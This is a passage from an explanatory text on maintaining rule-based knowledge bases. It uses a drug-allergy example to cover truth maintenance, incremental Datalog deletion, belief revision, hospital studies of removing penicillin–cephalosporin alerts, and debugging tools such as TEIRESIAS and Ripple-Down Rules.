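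Johan de Kleer, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had found Doyle's design limiting while writing programs to find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that every component works, derives what the circuit should do, and checks for conflicts with the measurements. It has to hold several contradictory sets of assumptions at once, but Doyle's module allows only one consistent set. Statements in the module may also switch between in and out many times before it settles.

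De Kleer's module instead gives each conclusion a label that lists the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. If Ana's entered facts are the assumptions and the rules are fixed, the labels are:

- C1: {F2, F5}
- C2: {F2, F3}
- C3: {F2, F4, F5}

The module updates labels whenever the engine reports a new record:

1. It takes one set from the label of each statement the record cites and merges them, doing this for every possible combination.
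2. It drops any merged set that contains another whole set from the label, because the smaller one is enough. It also drops any set that contains a known contradictory combination, which de Kleer calls a nogood.
3. If the conclusion's label has changed, it does the same for every conclusion that cites it.

Suppose a nurse also enters Ana's cephalosporin allergy directly, as F9. C1's label becomes {F2, F5}, {F9}, and C3's becomes {F2, F4, F5}, {F4, F9}. To see what follows without F5, the engine leaves F5 out of the assumptions it is considering and checks whether any set in the label fits inside the rest. For C3 the set {F4, F9} fits, so cephalexin stays contraindicated. If F9 is also left out, no set fits. The module changes no labels in either case, so the engine can switch F5 off and on for almost nothing. (The basic version doesn't accept "not" in its records, so it can't hold R3. De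 Kleer dealt with such defaults in a companion paper.)

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, but De Kleer considered the method practical for a thousand assumptions. Contradictions usually appear in small sets of assumptions, which rules out most of the larger sets before the module has to build them. The method suits problems where the engine must find all the solutions, and it does unnecessary work when one is enough.

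De Kleer writes that erasing a record completely is inefficient in every system of this type and that few systems did it correctly. If the erased record had helped to establish a nogood, the module has to restore the more specific nogoods it had discarded, and any label might change. De Kleer advises designers to add an extra assumption to any record that someone may want to withdraw. The engine can then withdraw the record by declaring that assumption contradictory. A similar method works for rules. If R1 has the further condition "R1 is in force", and the knowledge base has a matching fact, an editor can remove the rule by removing that fact.

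In *(A)TMS in Expert Systems*, a report on a German workshop about combining these modules with expert systems, Paulokat (1992) wrote that the theory promised a great deal but that "in practical work a lot of problems arise" in joining the two.

### Removing F5 by delete-and-rederive

Databases had a similar problem with stored query results, which they call materialised views. Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993), in *Maintaining Views Incrementally*, proposed two solutions for views written in SQL, the usual database language, or in Datalog, a language of if-then rules much like R1–R3. One solution is to store a count of the ways in which the engine has derived each conclusion and to delete the conclusion when the count reaches zero. This fails when support can run in a circle, as it does with mutual cross-reactions. The other, delete-and-rederive, copes with circles and needs no counts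 or records. It takes the layers in order and does three things in each:

1. Overdelete: remove every conclusion that depends on the deleted fact, directly or through other conclusions, even if it has other support.
2. Rederive: restore any removed conclusion that somebody also entered as a fact, or that some rule can derive in one step from what is left.
3. Insert: work forward from the restored conclusions, and from anything new, as in adding a statement.

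Rules can also perform the overdeletion. *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* describes how to generate one deletion rule for each condition of each original rule. R1 has two conditions, so it produces two deletion rules. One removes an allergy to class B when the allergy to class A has been deleted, and the other removes it when the cross-reaction between A and B has been deleted.

Two runs of the algorithm show the difference that F9 makes. In both, someone deletes F5.

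| Step | F1–F8 only | F1–F8 and F9 |
|---|---|---|
| Overdelete, first layer | C1 and C3 | C1 and C3 |
| Rederive, first layer | Nothing | C1, because F9 states it |
| Insert, first layer | Nothing | C3, from C1 and F4 by R2 |
| Second layer | Cephalexin becomes a candidate | No change |
| Final candidates | Cephalexin, clindamycin | Clindamycin |

Without F9, cephalexin comes back because the engine no longer finds a contraindication when it applies R3. The engine does not change C2 and C4, which never depended on F5. With F9, the engine removes two conclusions and then restores both, so the doctor sees the same list as before. C3 is missing from the store between those two steps, and if the engine answered a query then, it could offer Ana cephalexin. It therefore has to hold back its answers until the whole update is finished.

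Most later improvements try to avoid this wasted work. Hu and colleagues keep two counters for each conclusion. One counts its derivations by recursive rules, whose conclusions can feed back into their own conditions, as R1's can. The other counts all other support, including direct entry. With F9 in the knowledge base, both of C1's counters start at one. Deleting F5 reduces the recursive counter to zero, but the other stays at one, so the engine keeps C1 and never reaches C3. The engine can't rely on the recursive counter to keep a conclusion during overdeletion, because that counter may include circular support. Once overdeletion has finished, a recursive counter above zero shows that some derivation survived, and the engine can restore the conclusion without searching for one.

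That search can take far more work than the original derivation. In an example adapted from Hu and colleagues, a rule links two drugs if any patient takes both. Each of 1,000 patients takes paracetamol and one rare drug that nobody else takes. Deriving the links takes a few thousand matches. If the clinic then deletes all the rare prescriptions, the engine has to check for each rare drug whether some other patient still takes it with paracetamol. It may go through all 1,000 paracetamol patients each time, for a total of a million checks.

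In *Incremental Update of Datalog Materialisation*, Motik, Nenov and colleagues describe an algorithm that looks for other support for a conclusion before deleting it. For C1, the engine would find F9 at once and stop. The approach works well when many conclusions have several derivations, but the search takes time. Motik, Nenov and colleagues later compared three algorithms in *Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations Revisited* and found that none was best on all inputs. Searching first usually did well on small updates, while counting, and sometimes plain delete-and-rederive, did better on large ones.

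### Measured times

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed the deletion of a single fact in *FlowLog*, a system that compiles Datalog rules into programs that can keep their results up to date. Their test rules worked out which objects each variable in a Java program might refer to. The rules produced 4,986,481 such conclusions for the code of the Tomcat web server. After the researchers deleted one input fact, FlowLog updated the results in about 7 milliseconds, about 320 times faster than the 2.23 seconds needed to compute them again.

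Only one conclusion depended on the deleted fact, which is close to the best case for a deletion. Being ready for updates also takes memory and can slow the system down. On this type of analysis, FlowLog used about twice as much memory as Soufflé, a well-known engine that only computes from scratch. An earlier paper on the system, *FlowLog* (2025), reports that storing intermediate results slows it down on tasks with a few expensive rounds of inference.

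Zhao and colleagues measured updates for rules that refer to time, such as a rule that reports a fault in a power transformer if two gases have both passed a threshold in the last ten minutes. They deleted 100 facts at random. On a benchmark with 630,500 entered facts and about 1.4 million facts in all, their version of delete-and-rederive was 69.4 times faster than rebuilding. It was only about six times faster on a second benchmark, where about 46,000 entered facts grew to more than 30 million. The rules in the second benchmark rely heavily on their own conclusions, so a single deletion affects many more facts.

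Update time can vary widely even within one knowledge base. Hu and colleagues ran ten tests, each deleting 1,000 randomly selected facts from a set of 18.8 million about archaeological objects. Delete-and-rederive with counters took between 0.33 seconds and 95 minutes, depending on which facts were deleted. Rebuilding the results after a larger deletion from the same set took about 56 minutes. Across their eight test sets, updating became as slow as rebuilding when the deletion reached between 2% and 69% of the entered facts, depending on the set.

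For an allergy program, the number of edited statements is therefore a poor guide to how much work an update takes. Removing F2 affects only Ana. If a hospital has 10,000 patients with penicillin allergies and stocks 20 cephalosporins, removing F5 can withdraw 10,000 inferred allergies and 200,000 contraindications. A program that derives its conclusions when a doctor opens a patient's record avoids this mass update because it works on one patient at a time. The more elaborate algorithms are useful when the program must monitor all the patients at once.

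### Stale conclusions and facts that come back

Some systems delay updates on purpose. The PostgreSQL Wiki's *Incremental View Maintenance* describes deferred maintenance, in which the database updates its stored results later, for example when someone next reads them, when a user asks for a refresh, or at regular intervals. Updating on reading is safe, but updating at intervals leaves the stored conclusions stale between an edit and the next refresh. If a nurse records Ana's allergy at 9 a.m. and the list of candidates refreshes at midnight, a doctor who opens the list at noon will still see amoxicillin on it. A stale contraindication also causes harm by withholding a useful drug, but a stale candidate can cause an allergic reaction.

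The opposite failure is a deletion that doesn't last. Suppose a doctor sees C1, "Ana is allergic to cephalosporins", in the stored conclusions and deletes it because it is wrong. F2, F5 and R1 are still there, so C1 returns the next time the engine computes its results. Motik and colleagues limit their comparison of algorithms to changes in the facts that people entered. Such a change has a clear meaning, because the result should be the same as rebuilding from the edited facts. Deleting a derived fact has no single meaning, since there may be several ways to stop the engine deriving it. An editing tool should therefore refuse to delete C1 and instead show its support record.

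After a specialist deletes F5, F9 still keeps cephalexin off Ana's list, so the specialist may think the edit failed. If Ana did react to a cephalosporin, F9 should stay. But a nurse may have seen the program's own warning and copied it into the allergy record. F9 would then be an old conclusion from F5 stored as an entered fact, and an update algorithm could detect this only if the clinic recorded where each entry came from.

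### When a new statement contradicts old ones

Now suppose Ana has a supervised test dose of cephalexin without any reaction, and the allergist enters F10, "Ana is not allergic to cephalosporins". This contradicts C1, which follows from F2, F5 and R1, so no interpretation makes F2, F5, R1 and F10 all true. Under the definition of entailment, such a set entails every statement, including that amoxicillin is safe for Ana. Practical engines don't derive all these statements. One that only chains if-then rules would store both C1 and F10 and keep withholding cephalexin, unless someone had written a rule to report the contradiction.

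Logic establishes that at least one of the four statements must go, but not which one. The choices have very different effects:

| Give up | Effect on Ana's candidates | Effect on other patients |
|---|---|---|
| F10, the test result | None | None |
| F2, the penicillin allergy | Amoxicillin and cephalexin are added | None |
| F5, the cross-reaction | Cephalexin is added | The same for others with only a penicillin allergy |
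| R1, the cross-reaction rule | Cephalexin is added | All cross-reaction facts stop working |

De Kleer's module can leave the choice open. It records {F2, F5, F10} as a nogood and goes on drawing conclusions from any set of assumptions that does not contain all three. Doyle's module tries to choose, but only among conclusions that depend on some statement being out (not currently believed). It retracts one of these conclusions by creating a reason to believe the missing statement. For example, C4 depends on the absence of a contraindication for clindamycin, so the module could resolve a contradiction involving C4 by making clindamycin contraindicated. Nothing behind C1 depends on a statement being out, so in this case the module has no conclusion it can retract.

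The logicians Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out the standard theory of such choices, known as belief revision, in 1985. It doesn't pick a statement to give up. It lays down conditions that any reasonable revision should meet:

- The new statement is among the revised beliefs.
- The revised beliefs are consistent, unless the new statement contradicts itself.
- If the new statement fits with the old beliefs, nothing is given up.
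- The revised beliefs contain nothing that the old beliefs and the new statement do not entail together.
- Two logically equivalent new statements lead to the same revision.

Because the new statement must be accepted, F10 can't be given up. This is a strong assumption for a clinic, where the newest entry could be a typing error. The conditions allow any of the other three choices. The theory also describes how to construct a revision. Applied to the entered statements, the construction starts with the largest sets that don't entail C1, each of which leaves out just one of F2, F5 and R1. Someone then selects the best of these sets, and the revision keeps whatever the selected sets have in common. A clinic that can't rank the sets has to keep only what all three share, and so loses F2, F5 and R1. The ranking has to come from outside logic, for instance from a view about which statements have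 the best evidence. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that their conditions for giving up a belief allow exactly the results that this construction can produce.

The theory treats a person's beliefs as a set that includes everything they entail, so it fits a knowledge base poorly. Its recovery condition requires that anyone who gives up a belief and later accepts it again should get back everything they lost. If the clinic gives up C1 by deleting F5 and later enters C1 as a fact, F5 does not come back. Most editors would not want it to, because Ana's allergy is no evidence that the two classes cross-react in other people.

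In Ana's case, the clinic's best repair may be to delete nothing and add a condition to R1, "and the knowledge base does not state that the patient is not allergic to class B". F10 then blocks C1 for Ana alone, cephalexin becomes a candidate, and F2 and F5 stay in place for amoxicillin and for other patients. The drawback is that R1, like R3, becomes non-monotonic, so the engine must check whether each new test result requires it to withdraw an inferred allergy.

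## What happened when hospitals changed their drug-allergy rules

Several American hospital systems have deleted F5, or a similar rule, from their prescribing software, and researchers have counted the prescriptions before and after. In these hospitals the rule puts an alert on the screen, which the doctor can override, instead of removing a drug from a list as it does for Ana. Deleting the rule therefore changes a prescription only if it changes what a doctor decides.

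### Where the cephalosporin warning came from

Penicillins and cephalosporins share a chemical structure called the beta-lactam ring, and physicians once assumed that a patient who reacted to one class would react to the other. They had good reason to fear penicillin itself. Eric Macy, an allergist at Kaiser Permanente, writes in *Why Was There Ever a Warning Not to Use Cephalosporins* (2021) that early, impure penicillin caused allergic reactions at up to 1,000 times today's rate. In the late 1970s several editorials suggested that cephalosporins might also endanger patients with penicillin allergies, and the warning became part of medical culture.

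Studies from before 1980 put the cross-reactivity between penicillins and cephalosporins at up to 10%, but contamination may have inflated that figure. Chaudhry, Veve and Wagner (2019), in *Cephalosporins*, explain that manufacturers made the early cephalosporins from the same kind of mould as penicillin, and some experts think traces of penicillin remained in them. Some of the patients who seemed to react to a cephalosporin may have been reacting to those traces.

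Later research suggests that cross-reactions depend on the R1 side chain, a group of atoms attached to the ring that differs from drug to drug. *Penicillin and cephalosporin cross-reactivity* reports on 54 patients with a confirmed allergy to amoxicillin. About 35% also reacted to cefadroxil, a cephalosporin with the same side chain, but only one patient reacted to cefuroxime, which has a different side chain. Allergy to the ring itself seems to be rare. The German allergy society's *Guideline on diagnostic procedures for suspected hypersensitivity to beta-lactam antibiotics* cites a study in which one of 128 patients with past reactions to penicillins was sensitive to every beta-lactam tested. Cefazolin, the cephalosporin that surgeons commonly give to prevent infection, has a side chain that no other beta-lactam approved in the United States shares.

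For Ana, this evidence doesn't quite support deleting F5. Cephalexin has the same side chain as ampicillin, a close relative of amoxicillin, so it is one of the cephalosporins most likely to cause a reaction. Experts disagree about how much this matters. AAAAI's *Cephalosporins OK when there is a claimed penicillin allergy* (2021), from the American allergists' academy, describes a study of Kaiser patients in which even drugs with identical side chains produced few extra allergy reports, and the increase was no more specific than the one in patients allergic to unrelated antibiotics. A cautious specialist could replace F5 with a side-chain fact for each drug and a rule that compares them. But F2 records only that Ana is allergic to "penicillins", so the new rule would also need a fact identifying which one she reacted to.

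### The Kaiser Permanente experiment

Kaiser Permanente runs health plans in California with their own hospitals and doctors. On 20 December 2017, after its infectious-disease leaders had reviewed the literature, the Southern California region removed the warning against cephalosporins for patients with a recorded penicillin allergy from its records software. Northern California kept the warning. Macy, McCormick and colleagues (2021) compared the two regions over 2017 and 2018 in *Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use*. They analysed 4,206,480 patients and 10,652,014 courses of antibiotics, leaving out the week before and the week after the change. They counted a patient as allergic if the record listed a penicillin allergy, confirmed or not, because that entry triggered the warning.

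The table gives each type of drug as a percentage of all antibiotic courses for the group.

| Drug and patients | South, before | South, after | North, before | North, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cephalosporins, allergic patients | 17.9 | 27.0 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Cephalosporins, other patients | 25.8 | 26.4 | 23.7 | 24.4 |
| Clindamycin, allergic patients | 13.7 | 11.4 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Quinolones, allergic patients | 12.8 | 10.5 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
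| Penicillins, allergic patients | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The edit affected only the drugs it should have. Before it, allergic patients in the south got cephalosporins less often than other patients, and afterward they got them about as often. They still almost never got penicillins, just as amoxicillin stays contraindicated for Ana when someone deletes F5. The 17.9% in the first column shows that many doctors had been prescribing cephalosporins despite the warning.

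Macy and colleagues report the effect as a 47% increase, which is neither the difference between 17.9% and 27.0% nor quite their ratio. It comes from comparing odds, meaning the share of courses that were cephalosporins divided by the share that were not:

1. Among allergic patients in the south, the odds rose from 0.218 to 0.370, or 1.70 times.
2. Among the south's other patients, whom the warning never concerned, they rose 1.03 times. Dividing 1.70 by 1.03 removes whatever was changing for everyone in the region and leaves about 1.64.
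3. The same calculation for the north, where the warning stayed, gives 1.03. Dividing again removes changes that affected allergic patients everywhere and leaves about 1.6.

The researchers' statistical model, which also adjusts for age, sex and ethnicity, gives 1.47 (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 1.56). Other versions of the model give between 1.46 and 1.64. The researchers did not assign the regions at random, so some other difference between them could explain part of the increase. It would have to be something that changed around the end of 2017, only in the south and only for patients with a penicillin allergy on record.

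The study found no sign of harm. Before the edit, doctors in the south recorded a new cephalosporin allergy within 30 days after 1.0% of allergic patients' cephalosporin courses, compared with 0.9% after the edit. Deaths, days in hospital, treatment failures and infections with resistant bacteria did not change significantly relative to the comparison groups, so the study found no health benefit either, although avoiding beta-lactams is known to be associated with worse outcomes. Most of the confidence intervals included a 10% change in either direction.

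Anaphylaxis, the sudden and sometimes fatal reaction that the warning was supposed to prevent, is so rare that even this study provides little evidence about it. *Removing the EHR warning not to use cephalosporins* (Macy, Crawford and colleagues, 2020), an earlier conference poster on the same experiment, gives the rates. In the south, anaphylaxis rose from 0.0019% to 0.0035% of cephalosporin courses for allergic patients, and in the north from 0.0048% to 0.0064%, the same rise in percentage points. Given the number of courses, the southern figures come to about one case in the year before the edit and three in the year after.

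### Rochester, Montefiore and St. Louis

Other hospitals made similar edits, and the effects varied widely. *Cephalosporin use and patient outcomes following removal of penicillin–cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts* (Zimmer, Zagari and colleagues, 2026) covers three hospitals of the University of Rochester Medical Center in New York State. It includes only patients whose records showed a serious past reaction to penicillin, most often anaphylaxis, and whose first-choice treatment was a cephalosporin. *Evaluating the Impact of Penicillin Allergy Cross-Reactivity Alert Removal on Antibiotic Prescribing* (Miller, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers inpatients at Montefiore Medical Center in New York City. BJC HealthCare, a hospital network around St. Louis, silenced the alert only for patients whose reaction had not been serious. *Suppressing the Penicillin-Cephalosporin Allergy Cross-Reactivity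 Alert* (Russell, Krekel and colleagues, 2023) examines the result for all kinds of patients at two BJC hospitals, and *Impact of silencing automated penicillin cross-reactivity alerts on perioperative antibiotic prescribing* (Durkin, Nordman and colleagues, 2025) examines it for surgery at six.

| Hospitals and date of edit | Measure, among allergic patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rochester, July 2023 | Patients given a cephalosporin | 27% | 67% |
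| Montefiore, June 2024 | Antibiotic orders that were cephalosporins | 27.8% | 37.8% |
| BJC, March 2021 | Antibiotic orders that were cephalosporins | 27.7% | 33.2% |
| BJC surgery, same edit | Operations with cefazolin | 33% | 39% |

Rochester's increase is the largest but also the hardest to attribute to the edit, because the medical center rewrote its guidelines and ready-made order lists and trained its staff in the same period, and the study had no comparison group. The study was also small, with 118 patients before and 117 after. None of them had an allergic reaction to a cephalosporin, which is encouraging for people with a history of anaphylaxis, but only 78 patients in the later group received a cephalosporin. If the true reaction rate were 4%, a group of 78 would still show no reactions about one time in twenty-five. The later group also included nobody with the most severe kind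 of past reaction, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels.

Training doesn't guarantee a large effect. BJC ran a broad education campaign before it silenced the alert, but cefazolin use in surgery rose by only six percentage points among patients with a penicillin allergy, while it stayed at 55% among those without one. In Durkin and colleagues' main analysis, the trend did not change significantly, but it did when they moved the start of the intervention three months earlier to include the training. Results also varied considerably between hospitals in the network and between types of operation, although the edit was the same everywhere.

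The larger studies give more information about mild reactions. At Montefiore, 4,388 allergic patients received 24,643 doses of cephalosporins after the edit, and the hospital recorded one mild reaction. At BJC, doctors added a new allergy to the record after 64 of 14,999 cephalosporin orders, and the rate was similar before and after the rule change. Five of the 64 new allergies were serious. None of these samples was large enough to detect a change in anaphylaxis. *Sexually Transmitted Infections Treatment Guidelines, 2021* (2021) estimates one case of cephalosporin anaphylaxis per 52,000 people who report a penicillin allergy. At that rate, the expected number of cases among the Montefiore patients is less than 0.1.

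### How often doctors override allergy alerts

Doctors override most allergy alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they saw in 2023. A recent review that it cites found rates from 44% to 97% elsewhere. *Clinician Alert Interactions and Antibiotic Exposure in Beta-Lactam Allergic Patients* (Foster, Quartuccio and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians in Rochester had overridden 57.5% of the beta-lactam cross-reactivity alerts before their hospital suppressed them.

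Much of the overriding looks justified. In Alabama, only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy. The rest came from inferences about drug classes and related groups, like those R1 and R2 make. In 52% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug at the hospital after the allergy was recorded, presumably without trouble. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, found only one study that had followed up overridden allergy alerts. In that study, 19 of 320 overrides led to an adverse reaction, and the researchers judged none preventable because the doctors had good reasons to go ahead.

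These rates seem inconsistent with Kaiser's result, since removing an alert should change almost nothing if doctors override nearly all of them. Part of the explanation may be that hospitals differ, since Rochester's clinicians complied with more than four in ten alerts. Another part is probably that override rates count only the orders that doctors start. A doctor who has learned to expect the warning may prescribe clindamycin from the outset, so the software logs no alert. Doctors may keep following the old rule in this way after the alert is removed, which would also help explain the small change among BJC's surgeons.

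### Replacing a whole knowledge base in Seoul

In May 2019 a large hospital in Seoul replaced the commercial knowledge base behind all its medication alerts with a cheaper one from another vendor. It kept its own ordering system and the way it displayed alerts. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2023) analysed 829,474 emergency department prescription orders from before and after the change. The overall difference looks modest. The software produced alerts for 12.6% of orders before and 14.1% after, and the override rate rose from 60.8% to 67.4%.

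The totals hide large changes for individual drugs:

- Ketorolac, a painkiller, went from alerts on 62.2% of orders to 8.3%. The old knowledge base had a maximum single dose of 15 mg, so the usual 30 mg dose triggered an alert every time.
- Sodium bicarbonate went from 0.1% to 57.5%. The new knowledge base had a dose limit that emergency doctors often exceed on purpose, for patients with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood).
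- Propacetamol, another painkiller, went from 26.7% to 62.4%. The old alerts were mostly about pregnancy, and the new ones were mostly about giving the drug to children, which Korean guidelines advise against.

Allergy alerts seemed to follow similar rules in both products. Drug orders also changed, but the researchers could not link those changes to the new alerts. The largest change was a switch from the stomach drug ranitidine to famotidine, which happened because ranitidine was found to contain a carcinogen and doctors could no longer prescribe it. The researchers did not examine patients' health.

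The Seoul system kept working after the hospital replaced all its statements with a different vendor's, so it passed the test of separation. But neither vendor disclosed its rules, so the staff could not compare the two products line by line and learned about the sodium bicarbonate limit from the alerts. Keeping the statements separate is much less useful when the hospital's own experts cannot inspect them.

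### Why the warning lasted so long

Kaiser's edit came long after the evidence for it. Macy and colleagues cite studies from 1987 and 2004 for their statement that nobody has shown clinically significant cross-reactivity. *Mandatory linking of penicillin allergy "safety alert" with beta-lactam medication history* (Olans, Witt and colleagues, 2025) traces the spread of the cephalosporin warning in the meantime to a 2009 US law that required records software to check patients' medications against their allergies. Programmers responded by adding alerts, and almost every records system came to include this one. A rule stored as a separate statement is easy to copy into thousands of hospitals, whether or not it is right.

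Official sources kept supporting the old rule. The US label for cephalexin, in the copy on NDClist, still gives a figure of up to 10% for cross-reactions among beta-lactams. Hospitals also worry about legal liability if they switch off a safety alert, and some had to wait for their vendor. UNMC's *SBAR* (2021), a short proposal from the antibiotic specialists at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, proposes showing the alert only after severe penicillin reactions. According to the proposal, Epic, the hospital's records software, had only just become able to filter alerts this way. Until then, the hospital could turn the rule on or off but could not make it depend on severity.

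In each of these hospitals, the edit began with people who had read the medical literature, and nothing in the software would have prompted them to check the rules. The override logs would not have helped much either. In Alabama, override rates for the main drug classes ranged from 97.8% for cephalosporins to 99.5% for diuretics, so anyone using them to find the worst rules would have looked at cephalosporins last. Some of the cephalosporin alerts, however, concerned patients allergic to cephalosporins themselves.

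## Finding and correcting a wrong or missing statement

Override logs are a poor guide to wrong rules. A single wrong conclusion about one patient is more useful, because a short series of questions can trace it to the statement that caused it. David Poole and Alan Mackworth describe how in *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence. Knowledge-level debugging means finding errors in a knowledge base by considering only what its words mean and what is true in the world. It requires knowledge of the subject but not of how the engine works.

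The method relies on the engine being sound, meaning that it draws only true conclusions from true statements. A false conclusion therefore has at least one false statement behind it. Poole and Mackworth also consider conclusions that the engine should have reached but didn't, and engines that never stop. The programmer has to fix an engine that never stops, like the one that kept reversing R4.

### From a false conclusion to a false statement

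The search for a false statement goes like this:

1. Take the false conclusion and find the rule that produced it. If the engine keeps support records, the record names the rule.
2. Ask the expert whether each of the rule's conditions is true in this case.
3. If a condition is false, treat it as the new false conclusion and go back to step 1.
4. If all the conditions are true, the rule is wrong, because it has led from true statements to a false one. A false fact ends the search immediately, since it has no conditions to ask about.

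Suppose an allergist sees that the program has marked cephalexin as contraindicated for Ana and says that this is a mistake. The engine used R2, so the questions begin there:

1. Is cephalexin a cephalosporin? Yes.
2. Is Ana allergic to cephalosporins? No. The engine derived this allergy with R1, so the next questions are about R1's conditions.
3. Is Ana allergic to penicillins? Yes.
4. Do penicillins cross-react with cephalosporins? No. This is F5, a stored fact, so the search ends.

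The search in the example takes at most four questions, and only two if the false conditions come up first. The allergist answers them without seeing a rule or hearing about chaining. The search stays short even in a large knowledge base because it follows only one path back through the derivation. In Poole and Mackworth's example, a program about house wiring concludes that a lamp is lit when it isn't, because someone typed the wrong switch into one rule. The questions trace the error from the lamp through three intermediate points in the circuit to the faulty rule.

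The fourth answer depends on what "cross-react" means. If F5 means that everyone allergic to penicillins is also allergic to cephalosporins, it is false. An allergist who takes it to mean that some of them are would answer yes. All of R1's conditions would then be true but its conclusion about Ana false, so the search would end at R1, which would need a further condition. Either result is correct for the allergist's interpretation, but two experts who interpret the term differently would edit different statements, so whoever maintains the knowledge base has to write down what each term means.

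Caballero, Riesco and Silva, in *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging*, trace this kind of search to Ehud Shapiro, who developed it for logic programs in his 1982 doctoral thesis and called it algorithmic debugging. His debugger repeated the faulty computation, built a tree of its steps, and used the programmer's answers to find the error.

### From a missing conclusion to a missing statement

A conclusion that the engine failed to reach has no support record, so the search has to go through the rules that could have produced it:

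1. Look for a rule that would give the missing conclusion and whose conditions are all true in the world.
2. If there is one, the engine must have failed to derive at least one of its conditions. Treat that condition as the new missing conclusion and go back to step 1.
3. If there is none, the knowledge base lacks a fact or rule for this conclusion, and the expert has to supply it.

Suppose the pharmacist forgot to enter F3, and a doctor points out that amoxicillin should be contraindicated for Ana. R2 could have given this conclusion, since both its conditions are true. Ana is allergic to penicillins, and amoxicillin is a penicillin. The engine has the first fact but not the second. No rule produces drug classes, so the missing statement is F3, "amoxicillin is a penicillin". Finding a missing statement is harder for the expert than finding a false one, because several rules might have given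 the conclusion and the expert has to judge which of them should have applied.

Suppose the allergist complains that cephalexin is missing from Ana's list of candidates. This looks like a missing conclusion, and only R3 could have produced it. The engine has R3's first two conditions, that Ana has strep throat and that cephalexin treats it. The last condition, that cephalexin is not shown to be contraindicated, failed because the engine derived that it is contraindicated. No new fact about Ana or cephalexin would help, since adding facts never cancels a conclusion of R1 or R2. The search must instead start from the false conclusion, "cephalexin is contraindicated", and the four questions then lead to F5.

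The switch also works in the other direction. When F3 is missing, the doctor sees a drug on the list that shouldn't be there. This looks like a false conclusion, but R3 and its facts are correct, and the fault is a contraindication that the engine never derived. Each time the search passes through a "not", it switches from tracing a false conclusion to tracing a missing one, or the reverse.

### TEIRESIAS and the missing MYCIN rule

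Randall Davis built a debugger of this kind for MYCIN at Stanford several years before Shapiro's thesis, so that medical experts could correct the rules without a programmer. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, calls the program TEIRESIAS, after the blind seer in *Oedipus the King*, and prints a session dated 18 December 1975. MYCIN had named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely causes of a patient's blood infection. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and a kind of *Proteus*, were missing. TEIRESIAS dealt with the wrong answer first:

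1. It displayed the rule behind *Pseudomonas*, which applies to certain rod-shaped bacteria when their category is not known. The expert said that the rule was correct, but that MYCIN should have known the category, Enterobacteriaceae (a family of gut bacteria).
2. It displayed the two rules that could have established this category and marked the condition that had stopped each one. The expert said that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied to this patient.
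3. It asked whether a rule was missing. The expert said yes and typed one in.

"Category is not known", like "not shown to be contraindicated" in R3, holds when the system has not reached a conclusion, so tracing a false conclusion led to a missing rule. The expert wrote the new rule in English, with two conditions: the infection was primary bacteremia (an infection of the blood itself), and the sample came from a normally sterile site. TEIRESIAS translated the English mainly by spotting keywords. Its first translation had four conditions, two of them spurious, and the expert corrected it with a simple editor.

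TEIRESIAS then compared the rule with a model of similar rules. It built such models itself by counting which attributes appeared in existing rules on the same topic and which tended to appear together. This model summarised six rules, and those that mentioned the infection and the site of the sample usually also mentioned how the organism had entered the body. The new rule didn't, so the program offered to add that condition and filled in "gastrointestinal tract" from the patient's record. The expert accepted. The program then asked for the reason for the new rule, stored it with the author's name and the date, and ran the case again. All three errors were gone, because another rule could now use the category to suggest *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

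The check against similar rules could catch a forgotten condition, but it could also copy patterns from existing rules into new ones where they didn't belong. The system suggested the condition about the gastrointestinal tract because other rules had one like it and because it was true of this patient. If the rule would also have been valid for other points of entry, this condition made it too narrow. Davis acknowledges that the suggested condition may be too specific, and that when the existing rules are a poor guide to new ones, the system may "continue stubbornly down the wrong path".

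TEIRESIAS could also look for gaps before any case had gone wrong. An expert could ask where it needed more knowledge, and it would go through the topics with the weakest models first. For example, it might point out that it had only two rules for concluding that an organism was enterococcus. But the number of rules doesn't show whether any are missing. Davis notes that three or four rules may cover everything there is to know about one subject, while a hundred are too few for another.

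TEIRESIAS had very little testing. Davis created the error in the printed session by deleting a rule from MYCIN, which he chose to show as many features as possible. He also played the expert, whom the program addresses as "Dr. Davis". The chapter reports no trial with physicians. The session shows that the steps fit together, but Davis knew which rule was missing, and a physician who had never seen a MYCIN rule might have blamed one of the correct ones. Davis thought that adding one rule at a time suited the later stages of building a knowledge base, when only a few rules are missing. EMYCIN took over many of TEIRESIAS's features, including much of the rule editor.

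### Ripple-Down Rules

TEIRESIAS reran only the case that had exposed the error, so a new rule could correct one patient's diagnosis and make another's wrong without anyone noticing. Ripple-Down Rules limits this damage by confining each correction to where the error occurred. It grew out of Garvan ES1, a program that added comments for family doctors to laboratory reports at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. Richards (2009) writes in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that Garvan ES1 was one of the first medical expert systems in routine use, and that its maintainers developed the new method because they were frustrated with keeping the system up to date.

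They had noticed that experts don't really explain how they reach a conclusion. Experts give reasons why it is correct, and they choose those reasons to fit the case in front of them. Ripple-Down Rules therefore asks for a reason only when an expert disagrees with the program about an actual case:

1. The program gives a conclusion for a case, and the expert reads it.
2. If it is wrong, the expert enters the right one.
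3. The program retrieves the case that prompted the faulty rule, and the expert picks a feature that distinguishes the new case from the old one.
4. The program adds a new rule with this feature as an exception to the faulty rule, and stores the new case with it.

Each time the rules change, the program checks that it still gives the right conclusion for every stored case. In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes a rule.

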